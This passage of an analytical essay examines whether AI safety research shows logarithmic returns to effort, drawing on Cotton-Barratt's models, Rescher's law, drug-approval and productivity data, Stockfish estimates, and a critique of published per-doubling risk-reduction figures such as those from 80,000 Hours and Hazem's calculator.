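- **Best value first.** If researchers knew every problem's difficulty and benefit, they would start with the highest ratio of benefit to cost. The philosopher Charles Peirce gave much the same advice in *Economy of Research*, which was to pursue the most remunerative study until another would pay equally well and then carry on both. When difficulties vary widely and benefits do not, the ratios also spread over several orders of magnitude, so returns are again roughly logarithmic over some middle range.
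- **Easiest first.** This is a sensible order for researchers who know the difficulties but not the benefits.
- **All at once.** Researchers who know nothing about the problems might divide their effort equally among all those still unsolved.

Real researchers have partial knowledge, so Cotton-Barratt expects their results to fall between the first order and the last. He tested the last order in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems. Their difficulties start at 1, and each problem is 1.05 times as hard as the one before, so the hardest has a difficulty of 125. The table uses his set-up and adds the easiest-first column and extra effort levels for comparison.

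| Total effort | Problems solved, easiest first | Added by the doubling | Problems solved, all at once | Added by the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 53 | | 21 | |
| 500 | 66 | 13 | 38 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 14 | 58 | 20 |
| 2,000 | 94 | 14 | 81 | 23 |

When researchers start with the easiest problems and work up, each doubling of effort solves almost the same number of problems, as expected under logarithmic returns. When they work on all the problems at once, each doubling solves more than the last. In the spreadsheet, the value of one more unit of effort then falls only 1.4-fold between 1,000 and 2,000 units, whereas on a logarithmic curve it would halve.

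This happens because each solved problem frees effort for the rest, and by 2,000 units only 19 are left. (Solving all 100 takes about 2,610 units; Cotton-Barratt's total of 2,484 leaves out the hardest problem.) When he extends the list to 200 problems, so that the field is further from running out of them, the value of another unit falls by a factor of 1.9 over the same interval, close to the expected halving.

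Cotton-Barratt doubts that the 1.4-fold result applies to many real fields, because research usually raises new questions faster than it answers old ones. He thinks projects with a fixed list, such as the classification of finite simple groups in mathematics, may be an exception. He still expects the logarithmic approximation to break down near the beginning and end of a field.

People can check the many-problems argument against history, and Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Part 4*, compares it with records from research and industry. A single problem offers no such check, because if researchers double their effort on one hard problem, the most likely outcome under the model is that they still don't solve it. But if a field with hundreds of open problems doubled its effort and solved none, that would be strong evidence against the assumed curve.

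### Rescher's law of logarithmic returns

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for science decades earlier. *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) traces the law to Rescher's 1978 book *Scientific Progress* and finds that it fits data from nineteenth-century mathematics and physics, except in each discipline's early phases.

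Rescher distinguishes information, such as the mass of published results, from knowledge, which is the part that matters. He measures the significance of a new result by the proportion it adds to existing information. A small addition dI to a stock of information I therefore adds dI/I to knowledge, and summing these increments gives ln I. In *Epistemetrics*, Rescher (2006) names this law after the historian Edward Gibbon, who remarked that a year is a smaller part of a long life than of a short one.

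The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher* explains that knowledge therefore grows at a steady rate only while information grows exponentially. Likewise, progress on any logarithmic curve is steady only while effort grows exponentially. If the technical AI safety field keeps growing by 21 per cent a year and each doubling solves 10 per cent of the problem, the field will solve about 2.8 per cent of it a year. If the field stops growing, it will still make progress, but more slowly every year.

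Rescher's derivation is weaker support for the curve than Cotton-Barratt's. Its logarithm follows from the decision to count a result in proportion to what it adds to the existing stock, whatever the problems are like. The law is also about information, so it applies to effort only if doubling the spending doubles the information produced. Cotton-Barratt's derivation depends on assumptions about how difficulties and benefits are distributed, which could turn out to be false.

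### What the assumptions commit people to

The log-uniform model needs endpoints, because the total probability would be infinite if every doubling had the same probability indefinitely. Cotton-Barratt treats the model as a rough approximation to a smoother curve that rises and falls. In his illustration, the two differ by little more than a factor of 2 over the central range.

He also suggests a test for whether someone is ignorant enough to use it: no tenfold range of difficulty should hold more than about 30 per cent of the probability. A log-uniform prior passes only if y is at least about 2,150 times x, which means no doubling can hold more than about 9 per cent of the probability before work begins. Someone therefore contradicts themselves if they claim not to know a problem's difficulty to within a factor of ten but expect the first doubling within the range to solve a quarter of the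 problem.

Partial knowledge can also rule the model out. If a problem includes a routine part that will certainly take 1,000 researcher-years, success is impossible with less work than that, and much of the probability may lie just above it. If people know a slow but reliable method that would take 100,000 researcher-years, the probability has a spike there.

A log-uniform prior is a substantive claim, even where people know very little. Someone could just as well express ignorance by giving equal probability to every researcher-year between zero and 10 million. The chance of success within the first 10,000 researcher-years would then be 0.1 per cent, 250 times lower than the 25 per cent implied by a log-uniform prior from 1,000 to 10 million.

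Davidson ran into a similar difficulty when forecasting AGI in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy. The standard way of applying Laplace's rule gave a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, but only because it assumed a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year of research. Basing the starting chances on other ambitious technologies lowered the central estimate to 8 per cent.

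Davidson does support one part of Cotton-Barratt's approach. He measures research effort by percentage increases in researcher-years rather than absolute increases, because only percentages reflect deep uncertainty about the order of magnitude required. That is a good reason to prefer the log-uniform prior to the flat one, but it doesn't determine the values of x and y.

The weakest assumption in the many-problems argument is probably that benefit is unrelated to difficulty. If the easiest problems are also the most valuable, returns diminish faster than logarithmically. If a problem's value is proportional to its difficulty, every researcher-year achieves the same amount, and returns are linear. If one discovery accounts for most of the value, progress comes in a jump, and Cotton-Barratt recommends returning to the single-problem model.

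### Is alignment one problem or many?

Much of AI safety research concerns alignment, the task of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend. Chris Olah of Anthropic has drawn a well-known scale of how hard alignment might be, which runs from trivial, through making steam engines, the Apollo programme and the P versus NP question in theoretical computer science, to impossible. *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026) estimates the effort that parts of this scale represent, using rough figures its author obtained from language models.

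Alignment and related safety work had taken between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years by early 2026, with a middle estimate of about 10,000. Making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000, and rocketry up to the end of Apollo took about 3.5 million.

These figures can be used for z and y. If someone sees a 50 per cent chance of solving alignment by the time the total reaches 30,000 person-years, the gain per doubling is 32 per cent. If the same chance requires an Apollo-sized effort, the gain is 6 per cent. The Apollo figure varies only between 5 and 7 per cent across the range for past effort, from 3,600 to 27,000. The uncertainty about past effort affects neglectedness much more, because the chance that one more person-year makes the difference is 1 in 50,000 at the low end and 1 in 260,000 at the high end.

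The post's author expects alignment to resemble air or nuclear safety, where people add layers of precautions and keep fixing the gaps. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, similarly argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve. If they are right, the many-problems argument applies to alignment, and researchers should be able to see their progress.

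*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that this will continue. Researchers can fix the faults of current models because they can still read what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable. That stops working once models do things too complex for people to check. Hubinger thinks the field has mostly met the easy versions of its problems so far.

If the hard versions carry most of the risk, solving a problem brings more benefit the harder it is, and steady progress on today's faults is weak evidence of how much risk has been removed. The difficulties may also be unevenly spread. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, which ranks scenarios by the techniques that would be enough to align AI, describes big jumps in difficulty between some neighbouring levels. A field that had reached one of these jumps could double its effort and gain very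 little.

Hubinger's point about checking also affects the single-problem model. People can rule out the easy part of the range only if they would have noticed a success. If they can't tell whether a method works on systems smarter than themselves, they should not raise their estimate because nobody has announced a solution. In the earlier example, their estimate would stay at 1 in 92,000 instead of rising to 1 in 69,000.

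Alignment may also consist of several problems, where failure on any one is enough for a catastrophe. Neither argument covers this case. Davidson finds that having to meet several goals lowers the chance of success in the early decades of work. Suppose there are three such problems with independent difficulties, each with a log-uniform prior from 1,000 to 10 million researcher-years.

| Researcher-years spent on each problem | Chance that one given problem is solved | Chance that all three are solved |
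|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 25% | 2% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 13% |
| 1 million | 75% | 42% |
| 10 million | 100% | 100% |

Each tenfold increase now achieves more than the one before, although returns on each separate problem are logarithmic. Assuming a constant gain per doubling would overstate the value of early work and understate that of later work.

The many-problems argument seems to fit better for faults that researchers can already observe and test, and the single-problem argument if controlling systems smarter than people depends on a discovery that nobody has made. An estimator who is unsure can divide the risk between them. Suppose 3 percentage points of catastrophe risk come from such faults and 7 points depend on the missing discovery, and doubling the effort is expected to remove 10 per cent of each. The expected reduction is then 1 point, but nine times out of ten the doubling doesn't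 produce the discovery and removes only 0.3 points.

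## Evidence from the history of research

If the many-problems argument is right, each doubling of a field's total effort should solve about as many problems as the last. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) cites four kinds of evidence for this: drug approvals, experience curves, quality of life and the history of research. Drug approvals are the easiest to check, because regulators count them and companies report what they spend.

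### Drug approvals

Suppose regulators approve n drugs a year while research spending grows at a steady rate g, as it has for a long time. After t years they have approved nt drugs, and total spending to date has risen by a factor of e^(gt). Combining the two to remove t gives

drugs approved = (n/g) × ln(total spending now / total spending at the start)

This is a logarithmic curve, on which each doubling of total spending adds n ln 2/g drugs.

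The American record up to 2010 looks much like this. Scannell reports in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Approvals stayed at 20 to 30 a year, so annual spending must have risen about a hundredfold. That is 6.6 doublings, or one about every nine years. At 25 approvals a year, each doubling brought about 225 new drugs, whether in the 1950s or the 2000s.

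The logarithmic curve fits less well after 2010. On such a curve, yearly approvals depend on how fast total spending grows, so slower growth should mean fewer drugs. According to Healthcare Economist (2025), the industry's spending rose from $6.3 billion in 1979 to $61.1 billion in 2018 (in 2018 dollars), doubling every 12 years. Approvals have roughly doubled since 2010, whereas the curve implies that they should have drifted down, if anything.

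The choice of end date can change the type of curve. The *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) divides drug companies' spending by graduate wages to estimate how many researchers it would pay for. By 2007, drugs per researcher had fallen to an eleventh of the 1970 level, but by 2014 they had recovered to a fifth. Over the whole period, research effort grew by 6.0 per cent a year and drugs per researcher fell by 3.5 per cent a year, so approvals grew by about 2.5 per cent a year. If those rates had been steady, total approvals would be proportional to total effort to the power 2.5/6.0, or 0.42. Each doubling of total effort would then raise total approvals by about a third, instead of adding a fixed number as it would with logarithmic returns.

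Even a perfect logarithmic fit would be weak evidence that spending has logarithmic returns. When spending grows exponentially, the running total of anything that happens at a steady rate rises with the logarithm of spending, whether or not the money had any effect. For example, there were 15 leap years between 1950 and 2010, or a little over two for every doubling of drug spending. To learn what extra spending achieves, researchers need to study periods when it grew unusually fast or slowly, or compare fields where it grew at different rates.

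Scannell attributes the decline more to cheap generics than to the easy drugs having gone first, so it doesn't show the pattern that the many-problems argument predicts. Once the patent on a good drug expires, any new drug for the same illness has to compete with cheap copies of it. This pushes companies towards illnesses that they are bad at modelling in the laboratory, such as advanced Alzheimer's. Researchers have also given up some productive methods for good reason, such as the freer experimentation on patients of the 1950s and 1960s. Decoding Bio's *a conversation with jack scannell* also lists a habit of adding money and staff whenever a problem comes up. Some of these causes could affect AI safety too, but patent expiry has no obvious counterpart there.

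A count of approvals also treats all drugs as equal. The COVID vaccines let billions of people return to normal life, while most new drugs are only slightly better than what came before. The many-problems argument excludes fields like this, where one discovery can be worth far more than the rest. The count leaves out new uses for old drugs too. *biotech questions* (2024) gives the example of Humira, which is approved for nine conditions but counts once. And part of the recovery after 2010 came from drugs for rare diseases, so the number of eligible patients per new drug fell as the number of drugs rose.

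### Experience curves and proof times

An experience curve relates the cost of making something to the total number made so far. On a typical curve, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time that total doubles. If a product costs $100 and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the next three doublings bring it to $80, $64 and about $51. The savings are $20, $16 and $13, so in dollars the returns diminish faster than logarithmically. They are logarithmic only if progress is measured by the logarithm of cost. The curve is the same power law as in the earlier reading of tractability, in which each doubling solves a fixed share of what remains.

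Experience curves also measure production rather than research. A factory makes the same product repeatedly, whereas Cotton-Barratt limits the many-problems argument to one-off problems that are not too similar.

The relevant history for a single problem of unknown difficulty is how much work such problems took in the past. Cotton-Barratt suggests estimating the Pareto distribution's shape parameter from a broad class of solved problems. Mathematical conjectures look like good candidates because they usually have a publication date and, if proved, a proof date. Suppose 10 per cent of the conjectures still open after 10 years are proved by year 20. If proof times follow a Pareto distribution, 10 per cent of those still open after 100 years will be proved by year 200. If every open conjecture instead has the same chance of being proved each year, 65 per cent of those still open after 100 years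 will be proved by year 200.

Dates alone can't show which model is right, though, because the models are about effort. If the total work on a conjecture grows by a steady percentage each year, every year adds the same fraction of a doubling. The Pareto model then predicts a constant yearly chance of proof, even though that pattern would seem to refute it. An analysis of these records would also have to include unproved conjectures, since a list of successes makes problems look easier than they are.

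### Chips, crops and the whole economy

The most thorough work on returns to research comes from four economists. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compare research effort with progress in computer chips, farming, medicine, individual companies and the US economy. They find that the effort needed to double the density of chips is more than 18 times what it was in the early 1970s. To describe such cases they use the equation

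growth rate of A = α × S × A^(−β)

where A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers at work and α is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly progress gets harder as technology advances. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep A growing at the same percentage rate forever.

The growth rate of A is (dA/dt)/A, so multiplying both sides by A^β gives

A^(β−1) dA/dt = αS

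Adding up both sides over time, and writing E for the total effort since the level was A₀, gives

A^β = A₀^β + αβE

When β is positive and E is large, the starting term hardly matters and A is proportional to E^(1/β). The logarithm of A is then (1/β) ln E plus a constant. So in this model, returns are logarithmic if output is measured as log A and follow a power law if it is measured as A.

The table uses the 2017 estimates of β. The narrow crop figures cover research on better seeds, and the broad ones add research on protecting crops.

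| Output | β | A is proportional to total effort to the power | Effect on A of doubling total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 0.2 | 5 | 32 times higher |
| Cotton yields, narrow | 2.5 | 0.40 | 32% higher |
| Productivity of the US economy | 3.4 | 0.29 | 23% higher |
| Corn yields, broad | 4.5 | 0.22 | 17% higher |
| Corn yields, narrow | 7.2 | 0.14 | 10% higher |

Chips have by far the best returns in the table, even though each doubling of density now takes many more researchers than it used to. Chip research became harder quickly because the amount of research was growing fast.

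The model behind these estimates assumes that returns are logarithmic in log A for any positive β. The data only determine how steep the line is, so they don't test that assumption. Testing it requires a period in which effort stopped growing, because the model predicts that progress would then slow. What's New Under the Sun, a newsletter about research on innovation, points out that cotton and wheat yields kept growing at the same rate through long periods of roughly constant research. With the broad count of research, the estimate of β for cotton is negative, at −0.9, meaning that progress got easier.

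In two categories of cancer research, lives saved per unit of research rose substantially from 1975 to the mid-1980s before falling. Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas in some areas may get easier to find at first. AI safety is a young field, and if its ideas are still getting easier to find, the next doubling of research will achieve more than the last one did.

### How uncertain the estimates are

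The estimate for the whole economy depends on how the economists convert spending into numbers of researchers. With other wage measures, β falls from 3.4 to about 2.5, though the statistical uncertainty is much larger than this difference. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) add a second exponent, λ, to the model, so that a year's progress depends on S^λ. Doubling the number of researchers doubles a year's progress if λ is 1, but less than doubles it if λ is lower, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work.

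For the US economy, Erdil and colleagues estimate β at 5.4 and λ at 1.3, with standard errors of 2.5 and 0.8. The errors are large because productivity and the number of researchers rose almost in step from 1948 to 2014. The 67 years of data are equivalent to only about three independent observations for telling the two exponents apart. Erdil and colleagues can't reject a λ of zero, which would mean that the measured research had no effect on productivity, as in the leap-year problem. If we assume on other grounds that research has some effect, as most people would, the ratio λ/β is about 0.25, with a much smaller error. At that ratio, doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by 19 per cent.

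Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose contributors record every test they run. In these data, the effect of effort is statistically significant, and λ/β is about 0.83. A common shortcut, dividing the growth rate of output by the growth rate of effort, gives 2.4. Doubling effort therefore makes the program 1.8 times as efficient by the careful method and 5.3 times as efficient by the shortcut.

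The chess estimates also suggest that returns depend on how effort is spread over time, not only on the total. With λ at 0.39, doubling the number of tests run each day gives a 1.8-fold gain, while keeping the daily number fixed and testing for twice as long gives a 4.3-fold gain, even though both double the total number of tests. If safety research is similar, a field that doubles its staff to meet a deadline gains much less than one that has twice the time.

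There are two further reasons for caution. First, people may put more effort into a field because it is going well, so some of the apparent effect of effort on progress could be progress attracting effort. Second, Bloom and colleagues could report only cases where they could match a measure of output with the research behind it. They wanted to include the falling price of light, but didn't know how to add up the research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs that contributed to it. AI safety seems closer to the price of light than to corn, because a large share of the effort is indirect.

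### The choice of scale

Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises A by a fixed percentage. They call this "just a convenient definition" and say that a more accurate title for their paper would be about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why exponential growth should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues give no value of β for drugs and diseases because it would depend on the units.

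Stockfish, a chess engine, shows how much the scale can matter. Erdil and colleagues convert Elo points, the measure of chess strength, into efficiency with a formula in which each extra 143 points multiplies efficiency by e (about 2.7), so Elo is a logarithm of efficiency. The table applies their estimate of 0.83 and adds the score that the standard Elo formula predicts against an opponent that was equally strong at the start, counting a draw as half a win.

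| Doublings of effort | Efficiency, as a multiple of the start | Elo points gained | Expected score against the old opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.8 | 82 | 62% |
| 2 | 3.1 | 164 | 72% |
| 4 | 9.8 | 327 | 87% |
| 8 | 97 | 654 | 98% |

Each doubling raises efficiency by more than the last, adds the same number of Elo points each time, and eventually adds almost nothing to the expected score. All three columns describe the same work on the same program, so whether chess research has logarithmic returns depends on what the research is for.

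Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unclear whether to use a measure, its logarithm or its exponential. They advise picking the version that would grow exponentially if effort did. This makes the model usable, but it means choosing the scale to fit the curve.

Quality of life, the remaining item on Cotton-Barratt's list, has the same difficulty. Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of income. If income is a power of total research effort, as in the model above, then well-being rises with the logarithm of effort. But this logarithm comes from the assumption about what money is worth to people, so it is not evidence of how hard research is.

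For AI risk, the output that matters is the probability of catastrophe, and no historical record measures output on that scale. Suppose safety techniques improve as US productivity did, by 23 per cent with each doubling of total effort, and that the risk starts at 10 percentage points. If risk is inversely proportional to the quality of the techniques, the first doubling lowers it by 1.8 points, and 2.4 points remain after the seventh. If risk falls with the logarithm of quality, and the first doubling again lowers it by 1.8 points, about 1 point remains after five doublings and the sixth removes it. If the techniques are useless until they are four times as good as today's, the first six doublings don't lower the risk and the seventh removes all 10 points. The research record is identical in all three cases, so an estimator could not work out which one is right even from a perfect history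 of technical progress.

### Attempts to measure AI safety research

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have measured the returns to AI safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast AI development should go, says that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the monthly chance of catastrophe.

Research that makes AI more capable is easier to study. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), its returns can be estimated from how fast algorithms become more efficient and how fast spending on staff and computing grows. This shortcut was wrong by a factor of three for chess, and the paper lists many gaps in the data, but efficiency can at least be measured. Safety research also has some measurable results, such as the performance gap that AI agents closed in the experiment described earlier. Researchers could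 plot such a gap against effort, but they would still have to guess how closing it changes the chance of catastrophe.

Economic modellers therefore choose the number by judgement. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, measures safety knowledge by how far it lowers the logarithm of the hazard, so adding ln 2 to knowledge halves every later hazard. Gan bases the rate of learning on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent at full speed. The rate is set so that a 12-month pause would lower that chance to 40 per cent.

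Gan then assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half grows with the square root of the computing power spent on it. Doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 per cent of a company's computing therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Over 12 months at the model's starting rate, the original share would reduce later hazard to 36 per cent of its level, and the doubled share to 29 per cent. Gan says that the results come from risk judgements and are not estimates. They can show what someone's beliefs imply, but they can't be evidence for the size of the gain per doubling, because the model assumes that gain.

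In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) uses methods fixed in advance to measure how the work needed to keep a model at a given level of safety changes as models grow, which is different from measuring the returns to that work. Canale describes this relationship with a separate power law for each type of risk. If the exponent for some risk were 1.2, a model ten times as large would need about 16 times as much work. A safety budget that grew in proportion to model size would then fall behind, even if every doubling of effort solved as many problems as the one before.

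## Figures used for a doubling of AI safety work

Nobody has measured the gain from doubling AI safety work, so people who need a figure have had to choose one. Most published figures lie between 1 and 10 per cent, but they refer to different risks and kinds of effort, and one is copied from another.

### The score that 80,000 Hours dropped

80,000 Hours announced a new profile of AI risk in *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) and put total funding for the research at well under $10 million a year. In a 2017 version of the profile, Wiblin scored the problem 4 out of 8 for solvability, with a note that doubling the effort would reduce the existing risk by around 1 per cent. He put the chance of a serious AI catastrophe within 100 years at between 1 and 10 per cent, yearly funding at about $10 million and the number of people working on the problem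 at fewer than 100.

The profile's three scores add up to 27, which the 80,000 Hours rubric converts to a reduction in risk of about 3 in a million for one extra person. A direct calculation gives the same answer, since 1 per cent of a 3 per cent risk, divided among 100 people, is 3 in a million.

The organisation had interviewed at least five people with relevant expertise, but the profile gives no calculation for the 1 per cent figure. Wiblin also wrote that nobody knew whether progress would be fast or slow.

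The score is hard to reconcile with the rest of the profile. Wiblin thought humanity could probably overcome the technical challenge if it put in the effort, and he expected fairly rapid early progress because the easiest discoveries had not yet been made. But at 1 per cent per doubling, even a thousandfold increase in spending would remove only a tenth of the risk. The score and these views are consistent only if most of the risk would remain after researchers had solved the technical problem, for example because countries were racing each other to build AI.

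In the 2022 profile, Hilton rated tractability only in words, calling the problem "moderately tractable" and the judgement highly uncertain. Hilton gave numbers for the other two factors, estimating the risk at about 10 per cent, spending in 2020 at about $50 million, and the number of people working on the problem at about 300, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 to 1,500.

According to Zershaaneh, a newer article about AI systems that might seek power has replaced the 2022 profile. In it, 80,000 Hours calls work on the problem "neglected and tractable" but gives no solvability score. It cites a 2023 survey in which most respondents thought alignment was harder or much harder than other problems in AI, and acknowledges that some people think progress is virtually impossible unless all AI development stops. It still argues that many more people should work on the problem even if the chance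 of success is low, because the stakes are so high.

The 80,000 Hours figure of 1 per cent is therefore a judgement about a field of fewer than 100 people, and the organisation no longer publishes it. The figure would still apply to a field of 1,100 people if returns were logarithmic, but that is the assumption in question.

### The 2015 calculator

In 2015, Daniel Dewey and Cotton-Barratt published an online calculator that left the gain per doubling to the user. Its purpose was to estimate the chance that one person who joined the AI safety research community would avert an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. Users entered three numbers:

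- the total existential risk from highly capable AI, allowing for all the safety work that people will do
- the size of the safety community by the time risky systems arrive
- the percentage of the bad scenarios that doubling this community would avert.

The chance that one more person makes the difference is the risk multiplied by the share of bad scenarios that doubling the community would avert, divided by the number of people in the community. For example, if the risk is 10 per cent, the community will have 10,000 people and doubling it would avert 5 per cent of the bad scenarios, that chance is 1 in 2 million.

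One reader complained of having swapped one confusing question for two others. The reply was that the new questions were still hard, but that it was easier to intuit a reasonable range for them. Another reader thought early work would be worth more per person than the eventual size of the community implies. The reply was a guess that leaving this out changes the answer by less than a factor of ten.

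Dewey and Cotton-Barratt expected the method to be accurate only to within a few orders of magnitude, which was enough to compare the chance that a career in AI safety averts catastrophe with an average person's share of influence over the future. That share is at least 1 in 10 billion, because fewer than 10 billion people are alive. If the career's chance of averting catastrophe is much smaller than that, the person should probably do something else.

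With a 10 per cent risk and 10,000 people, the career passes this test at any gain above 0.001 per cent per doubling. That is a tenth of the gain needed for the lowest solvability score in the 80,000 Hours rubric. An estimate of 5 per cent would still give the right result if the true gain were 0.05 per cent. But passing doesn't show that AI safety is better than other careers that also pass, and comparing those would need a more accurate figure.

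A project abstract on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on AI risk, describes a more ambitious plan to model the effect of extra resources for AI safety, accounting for diminishing returns. The researchers planned to estimate the inputs from existing forecasts, expert opinion, and how well people had anticipated solutions to earlier challenges. The abstract contains no estimates.

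### How a comment became a default

The figure of 5 to 10 per cent per doubling comes from a comment on a 2022 forum post by Jordan Taylor about the expected impact of an AI safety career. Taylor assumed that, in the scenarios where safety work mattered, alignment researchers had a 10 per cent chance of averting a disaster. Taylor then divided this chance by the expected number of people in the field to estimate each person's impact.

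The commenter pointed out that this was an average effect and that the marginal effect should be smaller, because a field of 500 people should have much more than half the chance of success of a field of 1,000. The commenter preferred to spread the chance of success over several doublings of quality-adjusted total effort, and added that Taylor's results would be similar but a bit smaller if the next doubling reduced risk by a relative 5 to 10 per cent.

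The comment illustrated what such a figure would imply but gave no evidence for the figure itself. The range of 5 to 10 per cent also seems to come partly from Taylor's own assumption. Taylor had divided 10 per cent by the number of people, and dividing 5 to 10 per cent by the same number gives between half and all of Taylor's answer.

Another commenter doubted that anyone could write down a curve. Someone might think, for example, that one brilliant researcher could never solve alignment alone but an organisation with a hundred times as much talent could. A hundredfold increase is less than seven doublings, so if the first doubling adds very little, a logarithmic curve can't produce that result.

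Four years later, Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, used the lower end of the range as the default in a new calculator, so that each doubling of total research effort removes 5 per cent of the risk. Hazem, a first-year university student choosing a career, wanted to know how much someone would have to donate to GiveWell's recommended charities to do as much good as one additional safety researcher. Hazem cites the comments on Taylor's post for the 5 per cent figure, but writes that nobody has measured it and that it had to be made up.

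The meaning of the number has also shifted. The original comment and the default in Hazem's calculator both refer to total effort to date. But in replies to readers, Hazem describes the same input as 7 per cent per doubling of *staff*, then uses 10 per cent per doubling of staff in an example. With the calculator's figures for staff and researcher-years, confusing staff with total effort leads to the nearly 14-fold error described earlier.

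With its default inputs, the calculator values the career at about $5.1 million a year in donations to GiveWell's charities. But in May 2026, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety pointed out that Hazem had attributed to the group an estimate of a 0.75 per cent risk of AI catastrophe, when its 2022 estimate was 25 per cent. Hazem had also cited a January 2026 Samotsvety forecast that doesn't exist. Hazem couldn't remember where the 0.75 per cent came from, and blamed not checking numbers after using an AI model to find sources.

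In the calculator, the benefit of safety work is proportional to the risk, so correcting the risk input multiplies the benefit by 33. Raising the gain per doubling from the lowest published figure, 1 per cent, to the highest, 10 per cent, multiplies the benefit by only about ten. The Samotsvety member thought the other default inputs looked reasonable. Hazem now endorses the post only as a way of showing what a set of sceptical assumptions implies, and advises people to enter their own numbers.

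At least one of the published results also seems wrong. Lowering the gain per doubling from 5 to 3 per cent should reduce the $5.1 million by about two fifths, to roughly $3 million, but Hazem reports $1 million. Even if the calculator was still using the lower risk of 0.38 per cent from the previous test, the result should have been about $1.5 million.

Kwa chose the figure of 10 per cent as a baseline for problems in general, to argue that tractability varies less between problems than people often suppose. The figure is also sometimes useful as a starting point for AI safety, but using it this way assumes that AI safety is about as tractable as a typical problem.

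### The microdooms estimate

Another forum estimate starts from the size of the workforce and is expressed in microdooms, each a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. The author assumes that the risk from AI is above 20 per cent and warns that the models are extremely naive.

The main model supposes that a workforce of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points compared with no workforce, and that returns are logarithmic. If the curve starts at one worker, N workers lower the risk by

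20 × ln N / ln 100,000 percentage points

Going from one worker to 100,000 takes 16.6 doublings, so each doubling is worth 20/16.6, or about 1.2 points. With 350 workers, which was the author's figure for the field, one more career lowers the risk by

0.2 × ln(351/350) / ln 100,000 ≈ 0.00005

The author's result is 49 microdooms. With 1,100 workers, the same curve gives about 16, because the gain per doubling hasn't changed but the field is about three times as large.

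| Version of the model | Points per doubling | Microdooms averted by one career, at 350 workers | At 1,100 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.2 | 49 | 16 |
| 20 points would take 10 million workers | 0.9 | 35 | 11 |
| All 20 points come after the first 350 workers | 2.5 | 101 | 32 |
| 5 points instead of 20 | 0.3 | 12 | 4 |

Making the required workforce a hundred times larger reduces the estimate by less than a third. The starting point of the curve matters more. In the published version, the first 350 people have already removed about 10 of the 20 points. If they have removed none, each new career is worth twice as much.

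The same post has a second model, which assumes that the existing 350 people are lowering the risk by 10 points. That is an average of 286 microdooms each, nearly six times the answer from the logarithmic model. Yet the two models hardly disagree about the facts, because on the logarithmic curve the first 350 people also remove about 10 points, or an average of 291 microdooms each. The second model describes the average contribution of people already in the field, and the first describes what the next person would add. (In the second model the median person averts only 31 microdooms, because it credits a tenth of the workforce with 90 per cent of the impact.)

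To compare the estimate with the other figures, the 1.2 points must be expressed as a share of the risk. They are 6 per cent of a 20-point risk but 2.4 per cent of a 50-point risk. The workforce figure of 350 came from an attempt to count people, while the author assumed the other two inputs, 20 points and 100,000 workers.

### Checking a figure against beliefs about difficulty

| Figure | Gain per doubling | Share of what | Effort doubled | Where the number came from |
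|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours profile, 2017 | 1% | The existing risk | Yearly effort | Staff judgement after interviews |
| Comment on Taylor's post, 2022 | 5–10% | The remaining risk | Total effort to date | An illustration |
| Kwa's baseline, 2022 | 10% | The whole problem | Any resource | A reference point for all problems |
| Microdooms model | 1.2 points | (percentage points of risk) | Workforce | Two assumed inputs |
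| Hazem's calculator, 2026 | 5% | The remaining risk | Total effort to date | The 2022 comment |

All five figures are judgements, and none is based on a record of how much earlier doublings of AI safety work reduced the risk. The fifth is a copy of the second, so averaging the table would count one person's illustration twice.

Some of the other inputs in these calculations rest on data. People can count staff and spending, though they have to decide whom to include. Hazem's allowance for inexperience comes from a study of Norwegian universities, in which the less productive half of researchers produced about 15 per cent of the output, or 0.3 times the average per person. The risk figures come from surveys and forecasting tournaments, which measure what people believe.

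A person can still test a figure by working out what chance of success it implies for a given increase in effort. On the log-uniform model, 5 per cent per doubling implies a one-half chance of success within a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings. Ten per cent per doubling implies a two-thirds chance within a hundredfold increase, or 6.6 doublings.

The test also works in the other direction. In the last column below, the gain is taken as a share of the *remaining* risk, as in the 2022 comment.

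| Gain per doubling | Solved by 10 times today's effort | By 100 times | By 1,000 times | By 1,000 times, if each doubling removes a share of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 10% | 10% |
| 3% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 26% |
| 5% | 17% | 33% | 50% | 40% |
| 10% | 33% | 66% | 100% | 65% |

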